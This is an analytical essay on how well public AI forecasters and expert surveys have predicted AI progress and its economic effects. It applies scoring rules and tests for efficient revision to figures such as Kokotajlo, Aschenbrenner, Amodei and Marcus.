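Schmidt's first prediction was at worst a little early. In February 2026, Harvard (2026) quoted the mathematician Lauren Williams as saying that AI was "not so good at making a creative leap", but seven months later AI had solved Navier–Stokes. His second prediction was wrong. AI writes a lot of code, but Todd found no large effects on employment even by October 2026. If Schmidt had given each prediction a 90% probability, and the first had come true on time, his average Brier score would have been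 0.41, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by giving both 50%.

Schmidt also introduced both predictions with "we believe, as an industry". Sadki's *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* recounts that he called this outlook the "San Francisco Consensus" at a summit in Paris that July. He was a contrarian among AI researchers in general, but he was repeating a common view from inside AI companies, so they deserve much of the credit for the prediction about mathematics and the blame for the one about programmers.

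We also cannot calculate how far the outcome should shift trust from Marcus to Schmidt, because that depends on the probabilities they had in mind. The likelihood ratio is 90 if Marcus's "pure fantasy" meant 1% and Schmidt meant 90%, but 5 if they meant 10% and 50%.

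## The records of named bulls and sceptics

Most famous bulls and sceptics don't take part in survey panels. They make their forecasts in essays, interviews and bets, often without probabilities, and their admirers and critics choose which ones to remember. A fair assessment requires recording the wording and date of each forecast, comparing it with what other people expected at the time, and counting the misses as well as the hits.

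### AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 with numerical predictions for the following months. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its authors, graded the predictions for 2025. For each quantity, AI Futures Project estimates a "pace of progress", where 100% means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 50% means that it was half as fast.

The headline figure of 65% summarises several ways of averaging the results by category, which gave 58–66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the authors consider this a worse guide. In July 2026 they raised their estimate to about 75% as more results came in. Their newer analysis also leaves out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of which was badly wrong, so part of the increase may come from that omission.

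Dividing the time from publication to each event by the pace gives new dates for the scenario. In the original, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At a 65% pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen from August 2027 to the end of 2028. The authors expected somewhat later dates than these because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.

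| Quantity | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The last row comes from Todd, and Anthropic was the leading company by then. Revenue exceeded even this very bullish scenario's forecast, but the SWE-bench score rose from 72% by only a fifth of the predicted amount.

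Some of the grades depend on the forecasters' own judgement. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 66% of the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' April 2025 model. The forecasters also estimated both the predicted and the actual effect of AI on the speed of AI research. They judged that the speed-up was smaller than the scenario predicted, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025.

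The pace compares the scenario only with reality, so it can't show whether *AI 2027* added information to a consensus. At a true pace of 75% of the scenario's, someone who had expected 50% would have been just as far off as *AI 2027*. The closest match for a consensus is AI Digest's survey from a few months earlier, but its respondents were hardly typical, since Epoch AI describes the survey as tracking something like an "AI 2027 worldview".

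The survey's median respondent expected $16 billion in revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together. The scenario's forecast of $18 billion for OpenAI alone was more bullish and closer to the truth. On SWE-bench, a straight line to the survey's year-end median of 88% gives about 80% for mid-2025. The scenario's 85% was also more bullish, but further from the truth. Two comparisons are weak evidence, but a general lean towards fast progress in the scenario would explain both.

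### Kokotajlo's essay from 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story that describes each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) extracted 35 predictions for the first three years and graded them.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
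| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The post's own totals for the last two columns are 8 and 6, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.)

The share of correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, which is unsurprising for a story in which each year builds on the one before. The grader spent about an hour scoring the predictions, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author on *AI 2027*.

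The grader also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on), with 2 meaning that experts already agreed. Every prediction that was clearly wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, so Kokotajlo's worst errors came where he went beyond the expert consensus. An analyst would need his hit rate on the difficult predictions alone to tell whether he also gained by going beyond it. The ratings would also have to come from 2021, because by 2025 it was hard to remember how surprising a commercially successful chatbot would once have seemed.

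Kokotajlo reviewed his own essay in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had foreseen that AI systems would write "notes to self" before answering, and that developers would combine several systems into what he called bureaucracies, now called agents. He expected AI companies' revenue to cover training costs by about 2023. His forecast that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots by 2026 was too low. He also expected that AI would not have raised GDP growth by then.

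Kokotajlo wrongly predicted that a flood of AI propaganda would split the internet along political lines and that companies would train AI agents on video games. He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, when it was getting worse. He concedes that his predictions about chip factories weren't precise enough to grade properly, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years of some hits.

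This record looks less consistently biased than the one for *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo was too bullish about chip factories and propaganda but not bullish enough about chatbot use, and he didn't predict an economic boom, as someone who exaggerated everything would have. The grader found the technical predictions more accurate than the social ones and the essay slightly too pessimistic about AI's abilities. But nobody collected other people's forecasts on the same points in 2021, so it's possible that many researchers who followed language models closely would have written something similar.

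### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published his 165-page essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes the essay's main claim, that it is "strikingly plausible" that AI models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027.

This claim has a date but no probability. If AI can do that work by the end of 2027, a forecaster who meant 80% will have a Brier score of 0.04, and one who meant 30% will have 0.49. If it can't, their scores will be 0.64 and 0.09. "Strikingly plausible" could describe either forecast, so Aschenbrenner's supporters can defend the phrase whatever happens.

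The evidence so far supports the forecast. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August 2026, up from none in February. Anthropic says Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a high-level prompt while humans supervise. That falls short of replacing a researcher, but the forecast still has a year left.

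Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast shows how much a grade can depend on when it is given. *How did Leopold do?* (2026) used Claude to check his essay's claims against the evidence in March 2026, and Gemini to criticise the results. The highest estimate of AI revenue available then was $60 billion a year, while Aschenbrenner had forecast $100 billion by the middle of 2026. By July, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion. The forecast came true about on time if it referred to the whole industry, but was still a miss if it referred to a single company.

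Aschenbrenner was more clearly wrong in expecting open-source models to fade. In mid-2026, the best Chinese open models were only a few months behind the leading American models. His general advice was to "trust the trendlines", so if his forecasts prove right, much of the credit will belong to trend extrapolation, which an analyst could add to the consensus without reading his essay.

### Amodei's forecast about code

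One forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has attracted unusually close scrutiny. On 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code, but he didn't say whose code he meant.

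The deadline for the first part was therefore September 2025. The figures below are for Anthropic alone.

| Date | Share of Anthropic's code written by AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| May 2026 | More than 80% | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | More than 90% | Europa Press |

The May figure, from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, covers code that the company merged into its codebase. The September figure comes from a securities filing described in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Even on the most generous reading, Amodei's forecast missed its deadline and came true at his own company up to a year later. It was much further off at most other businesses, where Fortune (2026) put the share of AI-written code at about 20–40% in January.

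People who graded the forecast disagreed about whether it came true. Amodei said in October 2025 that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then clarified that this applied to many teams, "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judged it false because only a minority of teams had reached 90%. ITPro reports that Mike Krieger, who heads Anthropic Labs, later told an audience that the forecast had been right. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of graded forecasts, calls it false and adds that lines of code are the wrong measure. Redwood Research also doubts the measure, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. It guessed that engineers at a company with 90% AI-written code might be less than twice as productive as before.

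The critic, an analyst at Redwood Research, also had a stake in the outcome, having expected the forecast to fail and claimed a little over one bit of credit for this. The calculation assumes that Amodei gave a 65% chance of reaching the target within six months, and so a 35% chance of missing it. A forecaster who gave a miss twice that probability, 70%, would earn one bit, and one who was certain of a miss would earn the maximum of 1.5 bits (log₂(1/0.35)).

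The analyst also guessed that reaching the target would take 9 to 15 months in total. Anthropic's figures suggest it took 14 to 18, so this correction to Amodei's forecast was, if anything, slightly too bullish.

A forecast that missed its deadline may still have been useful. Suppose a panel had been asked the same question about Anthropic and had expected 90% to take 36 months. Amodei said at most six, and it took about 18. The best weight on his forecast would have been (18 − 36)/(6 − 36), or 0.6. If the panel had expected 12 months, the best weight would have been −1, because the panel would have needed to move its estimate away from his. Nobody seems to have asked a panel this question in March 2025, so the best weight could be positive or negative.

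Amodei's larger forecasts are still unresolved. In the same interview, he was 70–80% confident that in two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields and do any remote work that humans can. In 2025, Anthropic officially expected such systems sooner, in late 2026 or early 2027.

### Marcus, LeCun and Erdil

Gary Marcus has one clearly correct forecast with a set date. In 2025 he predicted that no single AI system would solve more than four of the tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had listed for a bet about AI in 2027. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this as correct and says that AI could perhaps do one of the tasks, the one on reading comprehension.

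This forecast may not have been contrarian, though. Brundage expected AI to be "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027, but he could have believed that and still agreed with Marcus about 2025. Without a probability from each of them for the end of 2025, we can't conclude from Marcus's success that he knew more. Marcus also forecast that humanoid home robots would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026, but people could easily disagree about what counts as very little. His dismissal of Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics should count as a miss.

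The record of Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who has long doubted that language models will reach human-level intelligence, is even harder to score. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists one forecast by him, that human-level AI is a decade away, and marks it as pending. It also marks Demis Hassabis's forecast of AGI in five to ten years as pending. Hassabis has a reputation as a bull and LeCun as a sceptic, but LeCun's estimate is at the far end of Hassabis's range.

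Forecasts like LeCun's can look bad because of when someone checks them. A forecast that something won't happen for ten years can fail at any time but can succeed only once the ten years are over, and the reverse is true of a forecast that it will happen within ten years. Analysts who grade only forecasts resolved by 2026 will therefore find failures among the long-range sceptical ones and successes among the long-range bullish ones. Short-range bullish forecasts have had time to fail, and they make up most of the misses on public lists.

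Ege Erdil is easier to assess because he gives numbers and explains them. In 2025 he said that simply extrapolating AI revenue growth would imply full automation of remote work within ten years, but he gave that outcome only about a 30% chance. He evidently doubted that revenue would keep growing at the same rate for a decade, as the extrapolation assumes.

Revenue had given this doubt little support by mid-2026. The leading AI companies' combined annualised revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and July, but a few months of fast growth are weak evidence about a whole decade. A year without full automation is also weak evidence for Erdil's view. If the chance were the same every year, his 30% would imply 3.5% a year and an 80% forecast would imply 15%, so one year without full automation favours Erdil over the more bullish forecaster by only 1.13 to 1.

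In 2024, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the odds of explosive economic growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. Erdil disagrees with bulls largely about how long this will take and whether benchmark scores are a good guide to how much progress is still needed.

### Output and employment

Cautious forecasts have done best on the economy. Todd found no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026, though there are signs of smaller ones. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes US research that found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22–25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar decline, but it wasn't closely linked to whether firms had adopted AI, so AI may not be the cause.

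Todd says that most forecasters expected no large effects by now, and he agreed, although he was bullish about AI's abilities. Kokotajlo expected the same in his 2021 essay. So a sceptic who shared this view was right but added nothing to the consensus.

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected annual US growth of 2.5%, compared with a typical medium-run forecast of 2.0% from government agencies and private forecasters. The economists on average gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, so they weren't sceptical about the technology. But even if progress is rapid, they expected growth of only 3.5%.

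The real contrarians are further from the consensus on both sides. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. Amodei has warned that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. A rise in unemployment that large would be obvious, but growth forecasts will take much longer to judge. Suppose a sceptic expects growth of 2.0% a year and the consensus is 2.5%. If annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an analyst would need about 70 independent years of data for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

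Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. A good record of forecasting benchmark results is therefore a poor reason to trust someone's forecast of unemployment, and the two kinds of forecast need separate scores.

AI use has spread faster than expected, even without large effects on output. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. A sceptic who predicted little effect on GDP because few people would use AI therefore made a correct forecast from a wrong assumption.

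### Why these records don't fit an encompassing test

An encompassing regression needs the outlier's forecast, a consensus forecast and an outcome for the same question, with both forecasts from about the same date. Almost none of the forecasts above meet these requirements. The few that do aren't a fair sample of what each person believed, so dropping the others wouldn't solve the problem.

People choose when to make public predictions, and list-makers choose which ones to grade. *2025 in AI predictions* describes its list as a convenience sample. Ten of its 12 graded forecasts were for some large or specific advance by about the end of 2025, and none of those ten clearly came true. AI Forecast Ledger looks for the "loudest" predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 was a hit.

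That one hit is questionable. The Ledger credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with predicting that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but he gave this a probability of only 16%, which a verdict of "hit" or "missed" leaves out.

One of the misses is questionable too. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The Ledger marks this as missed because the number of US radiologists grew by 17.3%, from 30,723 to 36,024, between 2014 and 2023. This growth shows that Hinton's advice was bad, but his forecast was about performance, and employment can grow even if a machine reads scans more accurately.

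Graders with no stake in the result would help, but they would still have to interpret vague sentences. AI models might do this cheaply. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* used OpenAI's o3-mini to grade Kokotajlo's predictions on a scale from 0 to 2, and its scores differed from the human grader's by 0.75 on average. It also graded a prediction about 2030, which can't be checked yet. o3-mini was an early model without web search, so current models would probably do much better, but they still couldn't supply a probability that the forecaster never gave.

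### Was nearly everyone too slow?

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026, while the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. But *2025 in AI predictions* found that forecasts about 2025 mostly overestimated AI. Part of the difference is that Todd also covers most of 2026, when AI made its biggest advances in mathematics. However, the choice of which forecasts to include could produce both results even from the same group and the same year.

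Suppose forecasts of a benchmark score are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, and the true score turns out to be 60. Then 75% of the forecasters were too low. Now suppose only people who expect more than 70 post a public prediction. They make up 9% of the group, and all of them were too high. Someone who read only the public predictions would conclude that every forecaster was too high, although a survey of the whole group would show that most were too low.

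Todd's conclusion fits LEAP's panel well. Its superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that figure by July. The conclusion also fits the surveyed researchers who expected AI to solve a famous mathematical problem only in the 2050s. It doesn't fit AI Digest's respondents as well, because their median forecasts for 2025 benchmarks were about right overall and too high on SWE-bench.

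The claim about company leaders is weaker. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, a reader should have expected it in six to 18. Amodei's forecast about code fits that range only at Anthropic, and only at the far end. Hassabis's statement about a Millennium problem was about two months early, though a rival company solved the problem. According to AI Forecast Ledger, two other forecasts failed: Elon Musk's in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

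A threefold delay is slight only when the original wait was short. Under the same rule, mass unemployment forecast for five years from now could arrive a decade late. The rule is also based only on forecasts that have already come true, because the others have no known delay. The leaders' remaining forecasts will either come true after longer delays or never come true, so the typical delay is probably longer than it looks now. The leaders also predicted their models' abilities much better than the models' effects on other people's jobs, as Schmidt's failed prediction about programmers also shows.

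### A lean or knowledge of particular questions

Most of these records could come from forecasters who always lean the same way. Musk has repeatedly predicted that AI would surpass humans within a year or two. Marcus was sceptical about both the list of tasks and mathematics, and was right only about the tasks. Aschenbrenner extended trends, which tends to beat a cautious consensus when progress is fast and lose to it when progress is slow.

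Amodei has described his own record in similar terms. He told Patel that the technology had advanced about as fast as he expected, give or take a year or two, but that he might not have predicted "the specific direction of code". But by March 2025 he did single out programming, and Krieger says people at Anthropic could already see where it was heading. Amodei's forecast seems to have drawn on inside information, but that information was limited to what he could see, since the forecast came much closer to the truth at his own company than at most others.

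Erdil and Kokotajlo are more likely to have broader question-specific knowledge, because neither takes the same side on every question. Erdil expects benchmark scores to rise faster than automation, which fits the small economic effects so far, but most forecasters expected small effects too, and his main forecast won't resolve until 2035. More of Kokotajlo's forecasts have resolved. The errors in his 2021 essay were mixed, and in AI Digest's survey he did well on both Cybench and public concern about AI. The median respondent misjudged those two in opposite directions, so always leaning the same way would have helped on only one of them.

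## What revisions to AI timelines show before the outcome is known

Most AI timelines, including Erdil's forecast for 2035, won't resolve for years. Until they do, nobody can calculate how much weight a bull or a sceptic deserves, but analysts can already test whether forecasters revise their forecasts efficiently. Nordhaus's condition is that an efficient forecaster's past revisions don't predict the next one. If the consensus moves in the same direction survey after survey, forecasters are probably responding to evidence too slowly.

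### How much a forecaster's beliefs should move

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, propose another test that needs no outcomes. It compares how much a forecaster's probabilities move with how much more certain the forecaster becomes. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and zero when the forecaster is sure. For a revision from *p* to *q*, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is:

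(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

An efficient forecaster who now says *p* expects the next forecast to average *p*, so the right-hand side averages zero. Over many revisions, movement should therefore equal the fall in uncertainty.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone waiting to see whether two coin tosses will both be heads. The probability starts at 25%, so uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability falls to zero and movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

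The table applies the test to three invented records of the chance that AGI arrives by 2035.

| Successive forecasts | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 40%, 20%, 40%, 20% | 0.16 | 0 | +0.16 |
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 0.03 | −0.15 | +0.18 |
| 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% | 0.03 | 0.15 | −0.12 |

The test is best at detecting forecasters like the first, who keeps changing their mind without learning anything. The other two drift upwards by 10 points at a time, but the test gives them opposite signs because one is moving towards 50% and the other away from it. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at detecting drift towards one outcome. An analyst who suspects that the AI consensus is slow to update should therefore also check whether successive revisions are correlated.

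Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, these people's forecasts moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified, and those who revised too much on one event tended to do so on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair passed the test once the researchers removed very short-term changes.

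Whether a revision later reverses may also depend on the strength of the evidence that prompted it. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in market data. If AI forecasters do the same, their revisions should tend to reverse after a routine benchmark result and continue in the same direction after a breakthrough.

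Few AI forecasters have a long enough record for the movement test. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the test on averages only when total movement is at least 3. A 10-point revision adds 0.01, so reaching 3 would take 300 such revisions.

Most people also publish dates instead of probabilities, and dates alone can't fail the test, because a forecaster whose expected date jumps by 20 years may have been extremely uncertain beforehand. The test works if the forecaster also gives a variance, because the expected squared revision to the mean date should equal the expected fall in variance. If the standard deviation falls from 10 years to 8, for example, the variance falls by 36, so the mean date should typically have moved by about six years.

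### Why dates drift later when nothing happens

A forecaster's median date should move later as time passes without the event, even if there is no other news. If the forecaster originally gave a probability of *q* that the event would have happened by now, the new median is the date by which they originally gave it a probability of (1 + *q*)/2.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median LEAP expert gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. If 2039 passes without AGI, the median moves from 2050 to about 2057, the date by which the original forecast gave a 62.5% chance. Someone who thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already, would move their median one year later for every year that passes without it.

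This is consistent with Nordhaus's condition, which covers every possible future, including those in which AGI arrives and the expected date jumps earlier. Analysts of unresolved timelines see only the futures in which AGI hasn't arrived. In those futures, a small move later is normal and doesn't show that the forecaster expected AGI too soon. An unchanged date implies that some progress was faster than expected.

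Statisticians call unresolved dates censored data, because we know the event hasn't happened yet but not when it will. We can still score each forecaster on the probability they gave to the event not having happened by now. This is better than dropping the forecasts, which would waste information, or counting them as wrong, which would be unfair.

For example, at the end of 2022, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was about 2050. Assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI, the probability that the next four years would pass without it was 54% under Kokotajlo's forecast and 90% under Lifland's. The absence of AGI so far therefore favours Lifland's forecast by about 1.7 to 1. If AGI arrived at the end of 2027, that would favour Kokotajlo's by about 3 to 1. Lifland has since abandoned his 2050 date, even though it is still favoured on this measure.

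### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers four times since 2016, and other groups have asked similar questions. The table shows the date by which each group's combined forecast gives a 50% chance of HLMI or a similar milestone.

| Survey | Who answered | Date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 people, many from an AGI conference | 2040 | 27 |
| 2016 | 352 researchers | 2061 | 45 |
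| 2019 | Newly contacted researchers | 2060 | 41 |
| 2019 | Researchers from the 2016 survey | 2076 | 57 |
| 2022 | 738 researchers | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 researchers | 2047 | 24 |

The surveys in the first two rows asked very different groups, so the 21-year move between them is weak evidence that anyone lost confidence during a period of rapid progress in deep learning. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 people in the first survey had attended a conference on AGI, while only 29 were among the 100 most cited AI researchers.

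The 2019 results show the same problem within a single study. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers who had also answered in 2016 moved their forecast from 2062 to 2076. If they expected a constant yearly chance of reaching the milestone, the three years that had passed would explain only three of those 14 years. Newly contacted researchers gave almost the same date as the 2016 survey, which by itself would suggest stable opinions, but they answered a slightly different question, about AI that could do almost all economically relevant tasks.

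Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' forecast date moved only two years earlier, but *2022 ai expert survey results* (2022) notes that the time remaining shrank by eight years, from 45 to 37. If researchers had assumed a constant yearly chance of arrival and learned nothing new, their date would have moved later, to 2067. They therefore did respond to progress, although this is hard to see from the nearly unchanged date.

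Their largest revision came a year later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives 2047 as the date from the 2023 survey, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 over the same year. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the questions were almost identical, so wording probably wasn't the cause. But the survey had expanded from two publication venues to six, so only some of the movement may be a real change of mind. Comparing only authors from the original two venues in both years would remove that difference.

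Who replies to a survey can also affect its forecast date. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 16% less likely than average to reply, and those who did reply expected HLMI earlier. If their response rate changed between surveys, the forecast date would change even if nobody's opinion did.

A survey's result also depends on the statistical method used to calculate it. *Forecasting AI Progress* gives 2058 as the result of the 2016 survey, three years earlier than the date in the table. That gap is larger than the change between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Analysts should therefore recalculate every survey with the same method before comparing the results.

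The title of the latest survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought", which suggests that the 2024 results moved earlier again. That would be the third move earlier in a row. If each move were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time. Timelines normally tend to drift later, which makes the run more surprising, but the surveys are still only modest evidence that researchers are slow to update.

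### Metaculus

Forecasts on Metaculus have moved much further. Sarma and colleagues report that its estimates for "weak" and "strong" AGI went from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, including for definitions that require robotics. The two definitions require different abilities, so an analyst should follow each question separately and check that its rules haven't changed.

Even this shift is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems. Augenblick and Rabin note that an efficient forecaster can go from 5% to 100% at most 5% of the time. More generally, the chance of ever rising from *p* to *b* is at most *p*/*b*. A forecaster in 2020 whose median estimate for AGI was 50 years away, and who expected a constant yearly chance, would have given it a 13% chance of arriving by 2030. If that forecaster was efficient, the chance of ever raising the figure to 50% was at most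 13/50, or 26%. A rise that large would be somewhat surprising, but it could easily happen once.

Forecasts that users haven't updated can also slow the median, as with the Riemann hypothesis. The median may then keep moving for months after active users have responded to the news. That would show that it is out of date, not that the site's users reason badly.

### LEAP's repeated question

LEAP has the cleanest comparison because it asked the same people the same question twice. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, panelists gave probabilities for how important AI will be by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. On that scale, credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

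| Group | 2025 mean | 2026 mean | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These figures cover only people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters, so new members can't explain the change. However, people who stay in a panel may differ from those who leave. The question also has a fixed year, so the results don't have the drift that affects forecasts of dates.

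The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 15% of participants raised their forecasts by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. If these were about 40 and 29 of the 264 participants, a simple sign test gives a p-value of about 0.2. The averages rose partly because of smaller changes. For example, the share of experts whose most likely outcome was level 8 grew from 38% to 53%.

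The superforecasters started with lower forecasts than the experts and closed about half of the gap. This fits the idea that they had been slow to respond to evidence the experts already had. But two rounds give only one revision per group, and efficient forecasters could have made the same revision after news that supported higher forecasts. A third round would show whether people who raised their forecasts tend to raise them again. LEAP could also run Augenblick and Rabin's test on each person's probabilities, since a version of it covers questions with several possible answers.

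### The AI Futures Project

Kokotajlo and Lifland have unusually long public records of AI timeline forecasts. The dates below come mainly from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Not recorded |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
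| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The earliest entries aren't strictly comparable with the later ones. Lifland inferred Kokotajlo's medians of 2070 and 2050 from the probabilities Kokotajlo gave for 2040. The November 2020 median of 2030 comes from a statement about a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. Part of the 20-year shift during 2020 may therefore be due to a change of definition.

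In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. AI Futures Project objects that some of them compared the most likely year in *AI 2027* with a new median. The actual medians moved later by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. If the yearly chance of the forecast event were constant, the median would move one year later for each year that passed without it, which would explain about nine months of that change. The same assumption explains nearly all of the change since December 2022. Kokotajlo's median was about four and a half years away at that time, so it would have moved to mid-2030 by January 2026, only a few months before the date he gave that month.

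Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because he had corrected mistakes in the group's model. Those corrections changed his forecast but weren't new evidence about AI.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They had seen strong results from new models, switched to a new version of METR's time-horizon measure, and concluded that the horizon was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

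The forecasts moved much further in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. Their new forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so they are comparable only with older forecasts that make the same assumption.

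These records are weak evidence that revisions are predictable. Up to April 2026, six of Kokotajlo's eight revisions and five of Lifland's seven went in the same direction as the one before. Coin tosses would produce at least that many matches about 14% and 23% of the time, respectively. The two men work together and share evidence, so their records are far from independent. Kokotajlo's moves to later dates during 2025 were also partly the normal effect of time passing without the predicted event.

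The movement test can't be used to evaluate their most dramatic revision. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029, and any revision from exactly 50% passes the test because the term (2*p* − 1) is zero.

### Testing whether outliers lead the consensus

Bulls often say that everyone else is slowly coming round to their view. To test this, take forecasts of the same event from two dates. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the earlier and later consensus and *o*₁ is the outlier's earlier forecast, the regression is:

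*c*₂ − *c*₁ = *a* + *b*(*o*₁ − *c*₁) + ε

A slope *b* of 0.3 means the consensus tends to close 30% of its gap with the outlier by the next survey. Probabilities for a fixed year work better than dates, which drift later and have no mean if someone thinks the event may never happen. The consensus should leave out the outlier's own forecast.

Survey noise can produce a positive slope even if nobody changes their mind. If the first median happens to be too low, the gap looks too large, and the median will probably rise next time. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points and the true gap has a standard deviation of 4, the slope will be about 4/(4 + 16), or 0.2. One solution is to split the respondents at random, then measure the gap with one half and the change in the consensus with the other.

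A positive slope that remains after this check could still mean that the outlier had foresight, influenced the other forecasters, or responded to the same news sooner. The same three explanations are possible for stock analysts who seem to lead their colleagues.

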